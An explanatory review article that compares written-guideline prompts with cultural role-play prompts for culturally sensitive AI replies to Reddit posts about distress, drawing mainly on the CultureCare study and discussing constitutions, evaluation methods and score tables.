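# Written Guidelines and Role-Play Prompts for Culturally Sensitive AI Responses

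## Two ways of asking a model to be culturally sensitive

A language model's reply is culturally sensitive when it recognises, respects and responds suitably to the cultural differences that matter to the person it addresses. *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that unadapted models mostly reflect the perspectives of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A developer who wants replies suited to other cultures can retrain the model or, more cheaply, write instructions for it. Two kinds of instruction are common. A guideline prompt lists written principles that a reply should follow. A role-play prompt tells the model to answer as a given kind of person, such as someone from the user's own culture.

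One post in CultureCare, a dataset that Liu and colleagues collected from Reddit, is by a writer with depression whose parents grew up in a Chinese culture where, in the writer's words, "depression doesn't exist". The parents love their child and also want an ideal child who will achieve at any cost. The writer has become so good at seeming happy that describing the pain brings accusations of manipulation.

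The top-voted human reply on Reddit advised this person not to confide in parents who aren't helping, and to find a responsible adult to trust. A model reply that Liu and colleagues print suggested trying to explain depression to the parents in relatable terms, and considering a therapist familiar with Chinese values who could help bridge the gap. Both replies mention culture, but they disagree about how to deal with the parents. Liu and colleagues also describe how well-meant advice can go wrong. A suggestion to cut ties for the sake of personal happiness may seem immoral where family duty carries great weight, and bluntly telling someone to seek therapy may add to their shame where mental illness is stigmatized.

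### What each prompt contains

Developers usually put instructions of this sort in a system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation and sets how the model should behave. For the post above, three system prompts might run as follows, in simplified wording:

- Plain prompt: Reply to this post as a Reddit user would.
- Role-play prompt: Reply to this post as a Reddit user from Chinese culture would.
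- Guideline prompt: Reply to this post as a Reddit user would. Respect cultural differences, consider the social and political conditions the writer lives under, and see the problem in its cultural setting.

The role-play version adds three words to the plain one. The model has to fill in the rest from its training data, including the Chinese Reddit user's age, where they live, and what they think of psychiatrists. When the role is a member of a named culture or country, as it is here, the technique is called cultural role-play. The guideline version states what the reply should attend to but never names the culture, so the model has to infer it from the post. The missing label probably makes little difference here, because the writer mentions Chinese culture outright. It could matter a good deal if a writer mentioned only a strict father.

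The two prompts reflect different ideas about help. Liu and colleagues suggest that cultural role-play might remove cultural difference as a barrier to empathy, since the model answers as someone from the user's own culture. They took their guidelines from a questionnaire for assessing counsellors who work across cultures, and a model following them answers more like a careful outsider.

Real prompts often combine a role with written rules. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026), a study of peer-like support for caregivers, includes a system prompt that opens with a role, a compassionate peer "who understands caregiving from the inside". The rest is mostly rules telling the model to name the emotion, stay close to what the caregiver said, avoid inventing scenarios and keep reassurance realistic. *CARE* (2026) gives the prompt for a Hebrew and Arabic support system that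 encodes the values of Sahar, an Israeli organisation offering emotional support online. It also has a role, an "empathetic and compassionate emotional support assistant", followed by instructions to validate feelings, ask open-ended questions, avoid diagnoses and suggest professional or emergency help if someone mentions self-harm. Both language versions are based on one English reference text, which contains nothing about culture, so a prompt can be written in someone's language without asking the model to consider their culture. If a mixed prompt does well in a test, we can't tell from the result alone whether the role or the rules were responsible.

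### Predicting a survey, knowing a culture, answering a person

Much of the research on culture in language models has a different goal from answering the post above. One line of work tries to predict survey answers. Researchers have a model answer questions as though it were a person from, say, Egypt, and compare its answers with those of real Egyptians. Role-play suits this task because the prompt names the population and the survey provides known answers to match. Liu and colleagues took their cultural role-play prompt from this work, where it had brought models' stated values closer to those of the country named. It was not known whether the prompt would also improve a reply to someone in distress.

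Other researchers test what a model has learned about a culture. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) introduced CEDAR, a benchmark of situations that draw different emotions from people in different cultures. It has 10,962 items in seven languages, covers 14 emotion categories, and uses human annotations as the correct answers. Across 17 models, consistency in a language did not reliably go with alignment with its culture, and culturally grounded understanding of emotion remained difficult. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025) similarly asked whether models comprehend Korean cultural context or merely process the language. They rebuilt English dialogues around Korean emotional life instead of translating them directly, including concepts such as *jeong*, a bond of attachment that grows over time. Recognising which emotion a situation evokes in Korea helps a model begin a reply but does not settle what it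 should say.

A suitable reply to one person can even conflict with an accurate prediction of what most people would say. Another CultureCare post comes from a 22-year-old Lebanese man who had recently told his family that he is gay. They did not accept it and became more religious, and he fell into what he calls a spiral of depression. Suppose a survey found that most people in his country disapprove of homosexuality. A model that gave the majority answer would predict the survey well, but sending him that answer could do him serious harm. Unlike the majority answer, the human reply in the dataset came from a practising Muslim who refused to believe that a merciful God would punish the young man.

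Avoiding offence and giving help are separate goals, even with a single reader. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) scores them separately. It defines cultural sensitivity as acknowledging and respecting differences in values, communication styles and practices, so that a reply neither offends nor alienates. It defines culturally aware helpfulness as offering support in a way that respects the recipient's norms. A reply full of respectful remarks about Chinese family life could score well on cultural sensitivity but give the depressed writer nothing to try.

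### Where the word "constitution" comes from

Liu and colleagues label their guideline prompt "guided principles / constitutions", and other researchers also write about constitution-style prompts. A constitution here is a written list of principles that shapes a model's behaviour, either in training or in the prompt. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic used such principles in training.

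The researchers wanted a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful content, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. After the model answered, they had it criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite the answer to remove the fault. They repeated this cycle, using one of 16 principles, chosen at random, each time, and collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. Then they trained a new model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

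In a second stage, the newly trained model produced two answers to the same prompt, and another model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a scoring model on many such choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward in further training. Crowdworkers found the final models significantly less harmful than models that had learned from human feedback.

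Bai and colleagues gave two reasons for the name "Constitutional AI". A short list of principles was enough to train a less harmful system, and anyone who deploys a general AI system has to choose some principles, "even if they remain hidden or implicit". They said they had chosen their own principles ad hoc, for research, and added in a footnote that a wider set of stakeholders should redevelop such principles and that developers should adapt them to the model's use and location. This is close to an argument for cultural adaptation, although all 16 original principles concerned harmlessness.

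One of their failures, also relevant to emotional support, shows that good principles can still produce stock comfort. Models that went through too much of the second stage began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions about race.

A guideline prompt borrows the list and leaves out the training. The developer supplies the principles when the model answers, and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay as they were. Take the prompt away and its effect goes too. This makes guidelines cheap to change for one country or one clinic. It also means that an experiment on a guideline prompt measures what a few sentences add to a model that training has already shaped, and the same sentences may add more to one model than to another. (Between the two lies the approach of the Reflect experiments, which check a reply against written principles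 at the time of answering.)

The training documents have grown very long. Anthropic released the current form of its constitution in January 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put it at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic builds it into the model through training, which includes generating synthetic data and ranking responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. In late November 2026, the web version of *Claude's Constitution* still described the text as crucial to training and as the final authority on the company's vision for the model. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

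In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. Rules are more predictable, and violations are easier to spot, but rules fail in situations that their writers did not foresee. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even where it does not serve the person might come to treat covering itself as more important than meeting that person's needs. For the writer whose parents deny that depression exists, the rule would produce the blunt referral that Liu and colleagues warn about. A guideline prompt that gives a principle instead, such as "see the problem in its cultural setting", avoids this but relies almost entirely on the model's judgement.

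### Who judges whether a reply is appropriate

Researchers measure appropriateness in four main ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

The cheapest way to evaluate replies is with a model judge, a language model that scores the replies of other models. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, giving it a post, a reply, one criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5. For cultural awareness, it rated whether the reply showed an understanding of the sociopolitical system affecting the writer, showed knowledge of the culture, and placed the problem in its cultural context. A judge can score thousands of replies. But when the criteria and the guidelines given to the model come from the same questionnaire, as they do in CultureCare, the scores partly measure whether the model followed its instructions.

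Liu and colleagues recruited two human raters from each culture, called in-culture evaluators, to choose the best reply to each post. They compared the resulting ranking of five prompts with the judge's ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the number of prompt pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five prompts make ten pairs, so without ties a τ of 0.6 means the rankings agree on eight pairs, and a τ of −0.6 means they agree on only two. For cultural awareness, τ averaged over three models was 0.6 on Arabic posts and 0.47 on Chinese posts. On German posts, τ was negative for all three models, between −0.2 and −0.6.

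The judge and the raters often agreed on the best prompt, and Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the lower ranks. This agreement is of limited help in choosing between role-play and guidelines, because each used alone mostly ranked lower. The prompts ranked first for cultural awareness usually also included the post's cultural signals, phrases that annotators had marked as showing a value, norm, concept or identity of the writer's culture.

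Raters who belong to a culture also have limits. Liu and colleagues searched forums for countries from Morocco to Oman to find the Arabic posts, and two raters can hardly represent all of those countries. Still, many studies use no raters from the cultures concerned. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses a language model to generate simulated patients with varied cultural backgrounds, under written rules against stereotyping. The reviewers were not matched to those backgrounds. They judged clinical plausibility and compliance with the rules, which an outsider can do, but they could not be relied on to notice details that would seem false to someone who grew up in the culture.

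Liu and colleagues had two psychologists rate 200 replies for safety and for usefulness in training students in cross-cultural therapy. When asked whether a reply showed an understanding of the role of culture in the person's distress (yes, partially or no), the psychologists gave the same answer 57% of the time. They agreed completely once the researchers merged categories to allow for partial agreement. The published ratings compare model replies with human replies from Reddit, but they do not separate replies produced with role-play prompts from those produced with written guidelines.

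Finally, survey match measures how close a model's answers are to those of real respondents in a country. It has the firmest reference point of the four, but it doesn't involve replying to anyone.

Most of the direct evidence comparing the two prompts comes from CultureCare, where Liu and colleagues tested both on the same posts with the same models. The people who wrote the posts did not rate any of the replies. Most other experiments test only role-play or only guidelines, on different tasks and with different judges, so the gains they report for each can't be compared directly.

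## The CultureCare prompts: seven counselling principles and a cultural role

CultureCare contains 462 Reddit posts by people in distress: 110 by Arabic, 141 by Chinese, 119 by German and 92 by Jewish writers. All but 44 come with the top-voted reply from another user. Liu and colleagues grouped the posts by the culture the writer identifies with, not by language or nationality, so an Arab writing in English from Canada counts as Arabic. Most of the Chinese posts come from people living in English-speaking countries, but 100 of the 119 German posts are wholly or partly in German.

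### How 9,160 posts became 462

Liu and colleagues searched mental health forums on Reddit, such as r/depression, for words like "chinese" and "arab", and searched forums such as r/lebanon, r/germany and r/Judaism for words like "depressed" and "trauma". They found 9,160 posts, but many were general mental health tips, reactions to world events, or posts unrelated to the four cultures.

Simple rules removed posts with a title and no text, posts without an "I" or a "me", posts in other languages, and posts with more links and numbers than words. Then a language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, filtered out posts it classified as lacking either personal distress or relevant cultural context. Each pass cut the number of posts by about 46%, and 2,671 remained. Human annotators rejected more than four-fifths of those, including one by someone who lived in Germany and wrote in a German forum but was not culturally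 German.

The filtering kept a post only if a language model, and then a person, could see a cultural background in it. The dataset therefore excludes people whose culture shaped their problem but wasn't evident in what they wrote. When a prompt leaves the model to work out the culture, the model has an easier task here than it would in ordinary use.

Each annotator read posts from their own culture. They highlighted each phrase that expressed distress and rated it light, moderate or high. They also highlighted cultural signals and sorted them into seven types, adapted from a taxonomy in Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025), *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*.

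| Type of signal | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Ideas or beliefs that carry a specific meaning in a culture | *Familismo*, the Mexican idea that family comes first |
| Knowledge | Things people learn through schooling or experience | The five pillars of Islam |
| Values | What people hold to be important or desirable | Respect for elders |
| Norms and morals | Rules for how people should behave | "You should behave like a happy and thankful child" |
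| Language | Slang, dialect, ways of speaking | "That sounds so sick!" |
| Artifacts | Objects that a culture produces | The Christian cross |
| Demographics | Mentions of nationality or ethnicity | "We are a Chinese couple" |

Annotating a post took about ten minutes. A second person from the same culture then spent five to seven minutes checking the annotations, mostly suggesting phrases to add. The annotators marked 1,523 cultural signals across posts and replies. The most common type was values in the Arabic material, norms and morals in the Chinese and German, and concepts in the Jewish, such as *Shomer Shabbat*, a term for someone who keeps the Sabbath. Objects, factual knowledge and slang were rare in all four, so facts about a culture's food and festivals cover little of what these writers discuss.

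### One post, five prompts

One of the Chinese posts is by a 20-year-old man who has had depression for about eight years. His strict parents pressure him constantly, and he has to meet "the expectations of being above the rest". In the extract Liu and colleagues print, he calls himself Asian and never mentions China.

The researchers tested five prompts on posts like his and printed four of them in full. All four instruct the model to give only the reply, to add no headings, not to mention its role, and to answer in the language of the post. They also give it the role of an "English-speaking Redditor", even when the post is in German.

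**Plain Redditor.** Liu and colleagues describe this prompt but don't print it. The model is told to answer as a Redditor and is given no information about the young man beyond what he wrote. This baseline is already a weak role-play prompt. Redditors tend to be informal and to talk about themselves, so a model with no role might have answered quite differently.

**Cultural role-play.** The prompt now assigns the model the role of an English-speaking Redditor "from Chinese culture". It doesn't specify that the young man is Chinese too, though the model could reasonably infer that its role was chosen to match his background. It also doesn't specify how to use the role, such as whether to bring up family duty or be careful about suggesting therapy.

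**Guidelines.** The model goes back to being a Redditor of no stated culture and receives seven guidelines for its advice. It should follow them "throughout the conversation" and look back at them before each reply, although there is only one reply to write. In slightly shortened form, they are:

| Guideline | In the combined prompt? |
|---|---|
| 1. Value and respect cultural differences | No |
| 2. Be comfortable with differences | No |
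| 3. Understand the current sociopolitical system and how it affects the writer | Yes |
| 4. Demonstrate knowledge of the writer's culture | Yes |
| 5. Communicate appropriately with the writer | Yes |
| 6. See the problem within the writer's cultural context | Yes |
| 7. Acknowledge cultural differences and be comfortable with them | No |

Guideline 6 probably helps the young man most, since it steers the model away from treating the pressure as a private conflict with his parents. Guideline 4 is harder to follow because "Asian" could mean Korean, Vietnamese or Indian, and a model that can't determine which may make only vague statements about Asian families.

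**Marked signals.** This prompt defines distress, its three levels of intensity and the seven types of cultural signal, then lists the phrases the annotators marked in this post. The eight years of depression are marked as moderate distress, the expectation of being above the rest as a value, and the strict parents as a norm. The model should use these marks to write a reply "that reflects empathy and cultural sensitivity".

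Every marked phrase is already in the post, so the marks give the model no new facts about the young man, only an insider's judgement about which of his words matter. A support service could hardly ask someone from the right culture to spend ten minutes marking each incoming message. A model could mark the phrases automatically, but it would make mistakes of its own, and Liu and colleagues tested only human marks.

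In the **combined** prompt, the model again plays a Redditor from Chinese culture and is given the marked phrases and four of the seven guidelines. Liu and colleagues removed guidelines 1, 2 and 7 because these deal with differences between cultures, and the model now plays someone from the writer's own culture. They call such items redundant on their project page.

The reasoning makes sense up to a point, since a fellow Chinese Redditor nominally has no cultural gap with the writer to be comfortable with. But the Chinese writers in the dataset range in age from 15 to 58 and live in places as far apart as Fuzhou, Melbourne and North Carolina. A 20-year-old in America and a retired person in Shanghai might have many differences to respect.

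Removing those three guidelines also increased the overlap between the instructions and the model judge's criteria, because none of the three has a matching criterion. Of the four that remain, three are the judge's criteria for cultural awareness, and the fourth, appropriate communication, is one of its two for language quality. The combined prompt therefore contains only the guidelines on which the judge marks the reply, which matters when interpreting the prompt's lead on cultural awareness.

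### A rating form turned into instructions

The seven guidelines come from the Cross-Cultural Counseling Inventory-Revised (CCCI-R). *Development and Factor Structure of the Cross-Cultural Counseling Inventory-Revised* (LaFromboise, Coleman and Hernandez, 1991) bases the inventory on a description of cross-cultural competence by a committee of the American Psychological Association's counselling division. The committee divided competence into beliefs and attitudes, knowledge, and skills.

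The inventory is a rating form for supervisors. A supervisor observes a trainee counselling clients from other cultures, then rates their agreement with 20 statements about the trainee on a scale from 1 to 6. Ten statements concern cross-cultural counselling skill, six sociopolitical awareness and four cultural sensitivity (Harun, Wan Jaafar and colleagues, 2022, *Reliability and validity of adapted cross-cultural counselling inventory-revised*). A higher total means the supervisor judges the trainee more effective at counselling culturally diverse clients.

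LaFromboise and colleagues tested the form in three studies. In the first, judges sorted the statements into beliefs, knowledge and skills, and largely agreed with one another. In the second, raters watched short scenes of cross-cultural counselling and gave adequately consistent scores. The third used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, and identified the three groups that are now the form's parts. The full form's internal consistency was 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that a trainee who scores well on some statements usually scores well on the rest.

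That kind of consistency doesn't establish what the form measures. Harun and colleagues cite earlier research in which CCCI-R scores had almost no correlation (r = 0.04) with scores on the Multicultural Counseling Inventory, a questionnaire that counsellors fill in about themselves, although both are widely used and seem to measure the same ability. The scores may differ partly because counsellors are poor judges of their own skill, in which case an observer's form is the better one to borrow from. Either way, the CCCI-R reflects only one of several views of competence.

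Many of the 20 statements don't apply to a chatbot. Liu and colleagues chose a subset because much of the inventory deals with professional responsibilities and in-person non-verbal communication. One statement, for example, is about a counsellor drawing out a variety of verbal and non-verbal responses from the client. A model that writes a single reply to a Reddit post can't see the writer's face or pause to let them say more.

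*Multicultural Competence and the Working Alliance as Predictors of Client Outcomes* (Gonzalez, Barden and Sharp, 2018) quotes another statement, in the version for clients, about the counsellor's awareness of "his or her own cultural heritage". A language model has no heritage in the ordinary sense, but it does have leanings from its training data, which Liu and colleagues themselves describe as mostly Western. The statement could have become a guideline such as "consider whether your advice assumes a Western family". None of the seven guidelines includes anything like this, so the prompts leave out the part of counselling competence that concerns one's own assumptions.

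The statements also change meaning when they become instructions. A supervisor who agrees that a trainee demonstrates knowledge of a client's culture is reporting something that happened. Telling a model to demonstrate such knowledge assumes that the model has it. A model that lacks it may still comply by stating a generalisation about Chinese parents too confidently. The three validation studies can't rule this out, because they tested how supervisors rate people and didn't test how a model behaves when given seven of the statements as instructions.

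### Who should write the principles?

The inventory comes out of the movement for multicultural competence in counselling, which Davis et al. (2018) trace to research on the worse mental health outcomes of racial and ethnic minorities in the United States. The movement's scope was disputed from early on. Sue, Arredondo and McDavis (1992) describe some colleagues who wanted to count class, religion, sex and age as culture, and others who preferred to limit the field to African Americans, American Indians, Asian Americans, and Hispanics and Latinos. Of CultureCare's writers, only the Chinese writers who live in America come close to fitting the narrower definition.

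Guideline 3, about the sociopolitical system, shows traces of this origin. It suits a client whose distress involves discrimination. When Liu and colleagues turned the same idea into a scoring criterion, they gave the model judge the examples of racism, immigration policies, gender inequality and class. But common themes in the German posts include childhood trauma after a divorce and partners who need time to process their emotions. There is little reason to bring up politics with someone whose parents' divorce "broke" them, and doing so would make the reply worse.

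Still, the objection is weaker against these seven guidelines than it would be against a list of American advice. "See the problem within its cultural context" doesn't prescribe independence from one's parents or anything else that is typically American. It leaves the content to the model, and the greater risk may be that the model supplies American content anyway. Participants in *The Typing Cure* (2024), an interview study of people who used chatbots for mental health support, felt that the recommendations often seemed like translations of stereotypically American responses. Some found this useful for subjects that carried a stigma in their own culture, but unhelpful when they were in real need. A principle that always pulled replies toward local norms would have made chatbots less useful to them for those stigmatized subjects.

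Harun and colleagues tried the inventory in Malaysia, in one of the few attempts to use it outside the United States. They had it translated into Malay and back, and split two double-barrelled statements, which raised the total from 20 to 22. In the study, 38 supervisors rated 205 trainee counsellors. The original three-part structure fitted the ratings poorly until the researchers removed six statements, which left one part with only two. The remaining statements were highly consistent (0.947), so the approach can work elsewhere with some changes. But because the ratings came from supervisors, they don't show whether Malaysian clients would have chosen the same 16 qualities in a counsellor.

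#### Cultural humility

Some psychologists prefer to start from cultural humility, which Hook, Davis and colleagues (2013) define in *Cultural Humility* as a stance toward another person that is "other-oriented rather than self-focused". A counsellor with this attitude works with clients to understand how they see their own background, instead of relying on what he or she has learned about their group. Research cited by Gonzalez et al. (2021) links the attitude to a better relationship between counsellor and client, but the evidence is correlational and comes from human counselling.

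In a prompt, the difference shows up in guideline 4. A humble version might read, "Don't assume you know what the writer's culture means to them. If it matters, ask." Without having to decide whether the 20-year-old is Chinese, the model could ask him whether he shares his parents' expectations, resents them or both, and whether there is a relative he trusts.

CultureCare could not have fairly tested a prompt based on cultural humility. The model writes only one reply, so a good question goes unanswered, while a confident remark about Chinese families can earn credit immediately. In the dataset's human replies, too, suggestions are the most common form of support in all four cultures and questions are the least common. Testing cultural humility would require conversations with several turns, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work.

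#### Letting communities write them

Another answer to the objection is to have the people concerned write the principles. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose this for national AI models, using Denmark as their example. Citizens suggest principles and challenge existing ones, and a committee of citizens and model developers decides. The proposal is meant for training, but the procedure would work equally well for a prompt. The text should show where each principle comes from, who wrote it and for whom. By that standard, the CultureCare guidelines do fairly well on sources but badly on authorship, because people from the four cultures did not help word them.

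Disagreement within a community is the hardest problem for any such scheme. A group of Chinese parents and a group of their grown-up children might write very different principles about family expectations. Beltoft and colleagues want the committee to mark a principle as contested when people still disagree after informed discussion and their disagreement follows social position. The document then includes the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing. Commitments grounded in human rights count as settled from the start, which would give some protection to someone like the gay Lebanese man in CultureCare whose family rejected him.

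How a model should handle a contested principle is still an open question. Beltoft and colleagues list several options, including presenting the range of views, following the majority by default, and handing the matter to a human. A depressed 20-year-old would get a very different reply under each option, and whoever trains or deploys the model would have to choose among them.

The evidence is a simulation with 1,000 artificial citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. The process counted as robust if, in at least 95% of runs, no more than a tenth of the adopted principles were harmful. It stayed robust until more than 55% of citizens were trying to push harmful principles through. But the simulation assumed that every developer acts in good faith. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three-quarters of the citizens acted in bad faith, the document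 typically consisted almost entirely of harmful principles. Much of the safety therefore came from the developers' seats, although the plan was meant to reduce developers' control over the text.

Denmark is also an easier case than CultureCare's cultures in one respect, because a state has a list of its citizens. It is unclear who would sit on a committee for "Chinese culture" when most of the writers live abroad. A small experiment would avoid this problem and could start right away, because Liu and colleagues already recruited people from each culture to mark posts and choose the best replies. Those people could write their own seven principles, and the researchers could test these against the seven from the inventory.

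### What differs besides the form

The CultureCare prompts differ in their use of principles and roles, but also in other ways, such as the information they give the model.

| Prompt | Culture named by the researchers | Guidelines | Marked phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Redditor | No | None | No |
| Cultural role-play | Yes | None | No |
| Guidelines | No | Seven | No |
| Marked signals | No | None | Yes |
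| Combined | Yes | Four | Yes |
| *Not tested* | Yes | Seven | No |

Of the two basic prompts, only the role-play prompt names the culture. If it produces a reply with more knowledge of Chinese families, the reason may be the word "Chinese" rather than the role. Liu and colleagues didn't include a prompt that kept the plain Redditor and added "the writer is from Chinese culture", which would have separated the two explanations.

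How much less effective the guideline prompt is for not naming the user's culture depends on the model as well as the post. The main tests used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024, and a stronger model would likely infer the culture from fainter hints. In a real service, leaving the culture out might be an advantage, because the developer often doesn't know it, and a role-play prompt that names the wrong culture could do more harm than one that names none.

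Only the guideline prompt includes instructions about the quality of the reply, which gives it an advantage over the role-play prompt. It refers to "the advice you give" and asks for understanding and appropriate communication. Some of its effect could come from this general encouragement to be caring, with culture adding little. CultureCare has no control prompt to measure how much, such as seven guidelines of similar length about being kind and practical that don't mention culture.

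Both prompts also cast the model as a Redditor, so the experiment can't show how the guidelines would work for a model that answers as itself. This matters to developers because few of them want their product to pose as an anonymous forum user. A cultural role also makes the model claim to share the writer's background, which is a further problem.

The most useful missing prompt is the one in the last row of the table, which includes the culture's name and the guidelines but no marked phrases. Together with the plain, role-play and guideline prompts, it would complete a two-by-two design in which the culture's name and the guidelines are each present or absent. Researchers could then test whether the guidelines help as much when the prompt names the culture as when the model has to infer it. If they do, a developer who knows the user's culture would have good reason to use both. If most of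 the benefit disappears, the guidelines were mainly helping the model identify the culture, which the prompt could simply name.

The combined prompt can't fill this gap because it adds the culture's name, the cultural role and the marked phrases to the guideline prompt and removes three guidelines, all at once.

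## The CultureCare results: what each prompt gained

A model judge rated replies written with guidelines as more emotionally supportive than those written with cultural role-play, for every model and every culture. The two prompts tied on cultural awareness. People from the four cultures also chose between replies and seldom put a reply from either prompt first.

### What the two scores measure

The judge, o3-mini, scored emotional supportiveness from 1 to 5 on empathy and helpfulness. Helpfulness here means practical advice that fits the person's problem. The cultural awareness score combines the three criteria from the counselling inventory: the sociopolitical system, knowledge of the culture, and cultural context.

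One CultureCare post is by a 17-year-old from Sudan with anger issues. He can't go to therapy because of stigma, and he thinks boxing might help. One model reply tells him it's awesome that he has found a way to manage his emotions. Another notes that Arab cultures expect men to be stoic and suggests he talk to a trusted relative or friend.

Both replies could do reasonably well on empathy. Under the marking instructions for cultural context, generic support that does no harm scores a 3, so the first reply would probably score no higher. The second might get a 4. But stereotypes score a 1 on the knowledge criterion, and the judge has to decide whether a remark about stoic Arab men is knowledge or a stereotype.

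### Scores for five models

Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on three small models and repeated the automatic scoring on two models about ten times larger. Each cell below gives emotional supportiveness first and cultural awareness second, averaged over the four cultures.

| Prompt | Aya 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Redditor | 4.58 / 3.37 | 4.15 / 3.12 | 4.00 / 3.24 | 4.03 / 3.54 | 4.24 / 3.36 |
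| Cultural role-play | 4.58 / 3.51 | 4.07 / 3.26 | 3.99 / 3.61 | 4.02 / 3.86 | 4.31 / 3.63 |
| Guidelines | 4.76 / 3.69 | 4.44 / 3.30 | 4.41 / 3.49 | 4.25 / 3.85 | 4.64 / 3.53 |
| Marked signals | 4.79 / 3.59 | 4.36 / 3.34 | 4.35 / 3.44 | 4.10 / 3.78 | 4.29 / 3.41 |
| Combined | 4.85 / 4.16 | 4.18 / 3.53 | 4.31 / 3.77 | 4.01 / 4.02 | 4.41 / 3.83 |

Compared with the plain prompt, role-play and guidelines each raised cultural awareness by 0.25 points on average. Guidelines also raised emotional supportiveness by 0.30, while role-play left it unchanged. Subtracting the role-play score from the guideline score gives the direct comparison:

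| Guidelines minus role-play | Aya 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional supportiveness | +0.18 | +0.37 | +0.42 | +0.23 | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Cultural awareness | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The individual comparisons largely match the averages. Guidelines scored higher than role-play on emotional support in all 20 combinations of five models and four cultures. On cultural awareness, guidelines scored higher in nine, role-play scored higher in ten, and one was a tie.

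This doesn't match the published text, in which Liu and colleagues state that role-play did worse than guidelines and marked signals on both scores. On cultural awareness, role-play beat both for three of the five models. Guidelines did have a higher average cultural awareness score than role-play across the three small models, but only by 0.03 points, and that lead was due to Aya. In the corresponding sentence of their August 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues claimed that role-play did worse only on emotional support, and their results support this.

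The prompt combining guidelines with role-play scored highest on cultural awareness for all five models, by 0.16 to 0.47 points over the next best prompt. On emotional support, however, it scored 0.10 to 0.26 points below guidelines alone for every model except Aya.

#### Could better writing explain the emotional lead?

Some of the small models wrote poorly in languages other than English, and guidelines seem to have helped. On German posts, Qwen 7B scored 4.74 for language quality with role-play and 4.97 with guidelines. This difference may explain some of the guidelines' lead, since a judge might well find a clumsy reply less caring, but it can't explain most of it. On the Chinese posts, nearly all of which were in English, Qwen 7B's language scores were almost identical under the two prompts, and guidelines still led by 0.44 on emotional support.

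Role-play lowered emotional supportiveness on the Arabic posts for all five models, by 0.11 on average. A faithful imitation of Arab Redditors shouldn't have had this effect, because annotators rated the human replies to Arabic posts the most empathetic of the four cultures. However, each group of annotators rated only replies from its own culture.

#### The posts mattered more than the prompt

With the plain prompt, cultural awareness averaged 3.88 on Jewish posts and 2.80 on German ones. This gap is about twice the average gain from even the combined prompt. The Jewish material contains nearly six marked cultural signals per post, counting those in the replies, and the German material fewer than three. A reply to someone who writes about a rabbi and the Sabbath almost has to mention Jewish life, but a reply to someone whose parents divorced can be kind and useful without mentioning Germany.

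Under the marking instructions, a reply that ignores "cultural relevance entirely" gets a 1 for knowledge, the same mark as an offensive stereotype. The low German scores may therefore mean only that the replies didn't bring up culture, which was probably right for some of these posts.

### What readers from each culture chose

For each of the three small models, the two raters from each culture read the model's replies to 30 posts alongside the human replies from Reddit. They picked the most emotionally supportive reply and, separately, the most culturally aware one. With four cultures, three models and two questions, there were 24 contests.

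| Prompt | First on emotional support | First on cultural awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Redditor | 0 | 0 |
| Cultural role-play | 0 | 0 |
| Guidelines | 3 | 0 |
| Marked signals | 5 | 4 |
| Combined | 4 | 8 |

Guidelines ranked first for Qwen on Arabic posts and for Llama on Chinese and German posts. Every prompt that ranked first on cultural awareness included the marked phrases. In the raters' judgment, the most useful addition to a prompt was an insider's reading of the particular post, which neither a role nor a list of principles provides.

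The published results don't show whether the raters preferred guidelines or role-play, which is the comparison that matters to a developer without such annotators. They list only the winner of each contest. Two raters each chose among six replies to 30 posts, making 60 choices, so a prompt could have come first with as few as 11. Role-play may have finished a close second to the combined prompt or a distant last. The three emotional wins are slight evidence for guidelines, and the judge's scores also favour them.

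The instructions to raters also favoured replies written in a cultural role. Their example of good culturally aware wording began "As someone from a similar cultural background", which a model playing a Redditor from the writer's culture is far more likely to write than a model following guidelines. Liu and colleagues found that Aya's replies contained more self-disclosure, in which the replier claims to have had the same experience, with the combined prompt than with role-play alone. The raters' example therefore resembled the sentences that the winning prompt tends to produce. Role-play alone won nothing despite this advantage.

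The human replies did badly. On emotional support they ranked last or second to last in 10 of 12 contests.

### What the two psychologists compared

The two psychologists rated the safety of 50 replies by Reddit users and 50 by adapted models. They then rated another 100 model replies for cultural understanding and usefulness in training psychology students. The last two columns show the percentage of replies to which both psychologists gave exactly the same rating, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects that percentage for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

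| Rating | Adapted models | Reddit users | Same rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds no new distress (agree or strongly agree) | 80% | 28% | 31% | 0.09 |
| Understands the person's experience (strongly agree) | 30% | 4% | 46% | 0.11 |
| Conveys warmth and support (strongly agree) | 34% | 2% | 54% | 0.24 |
| Understands the role of culture (yes) | 67% | Not rated | 57% | 0.21 |
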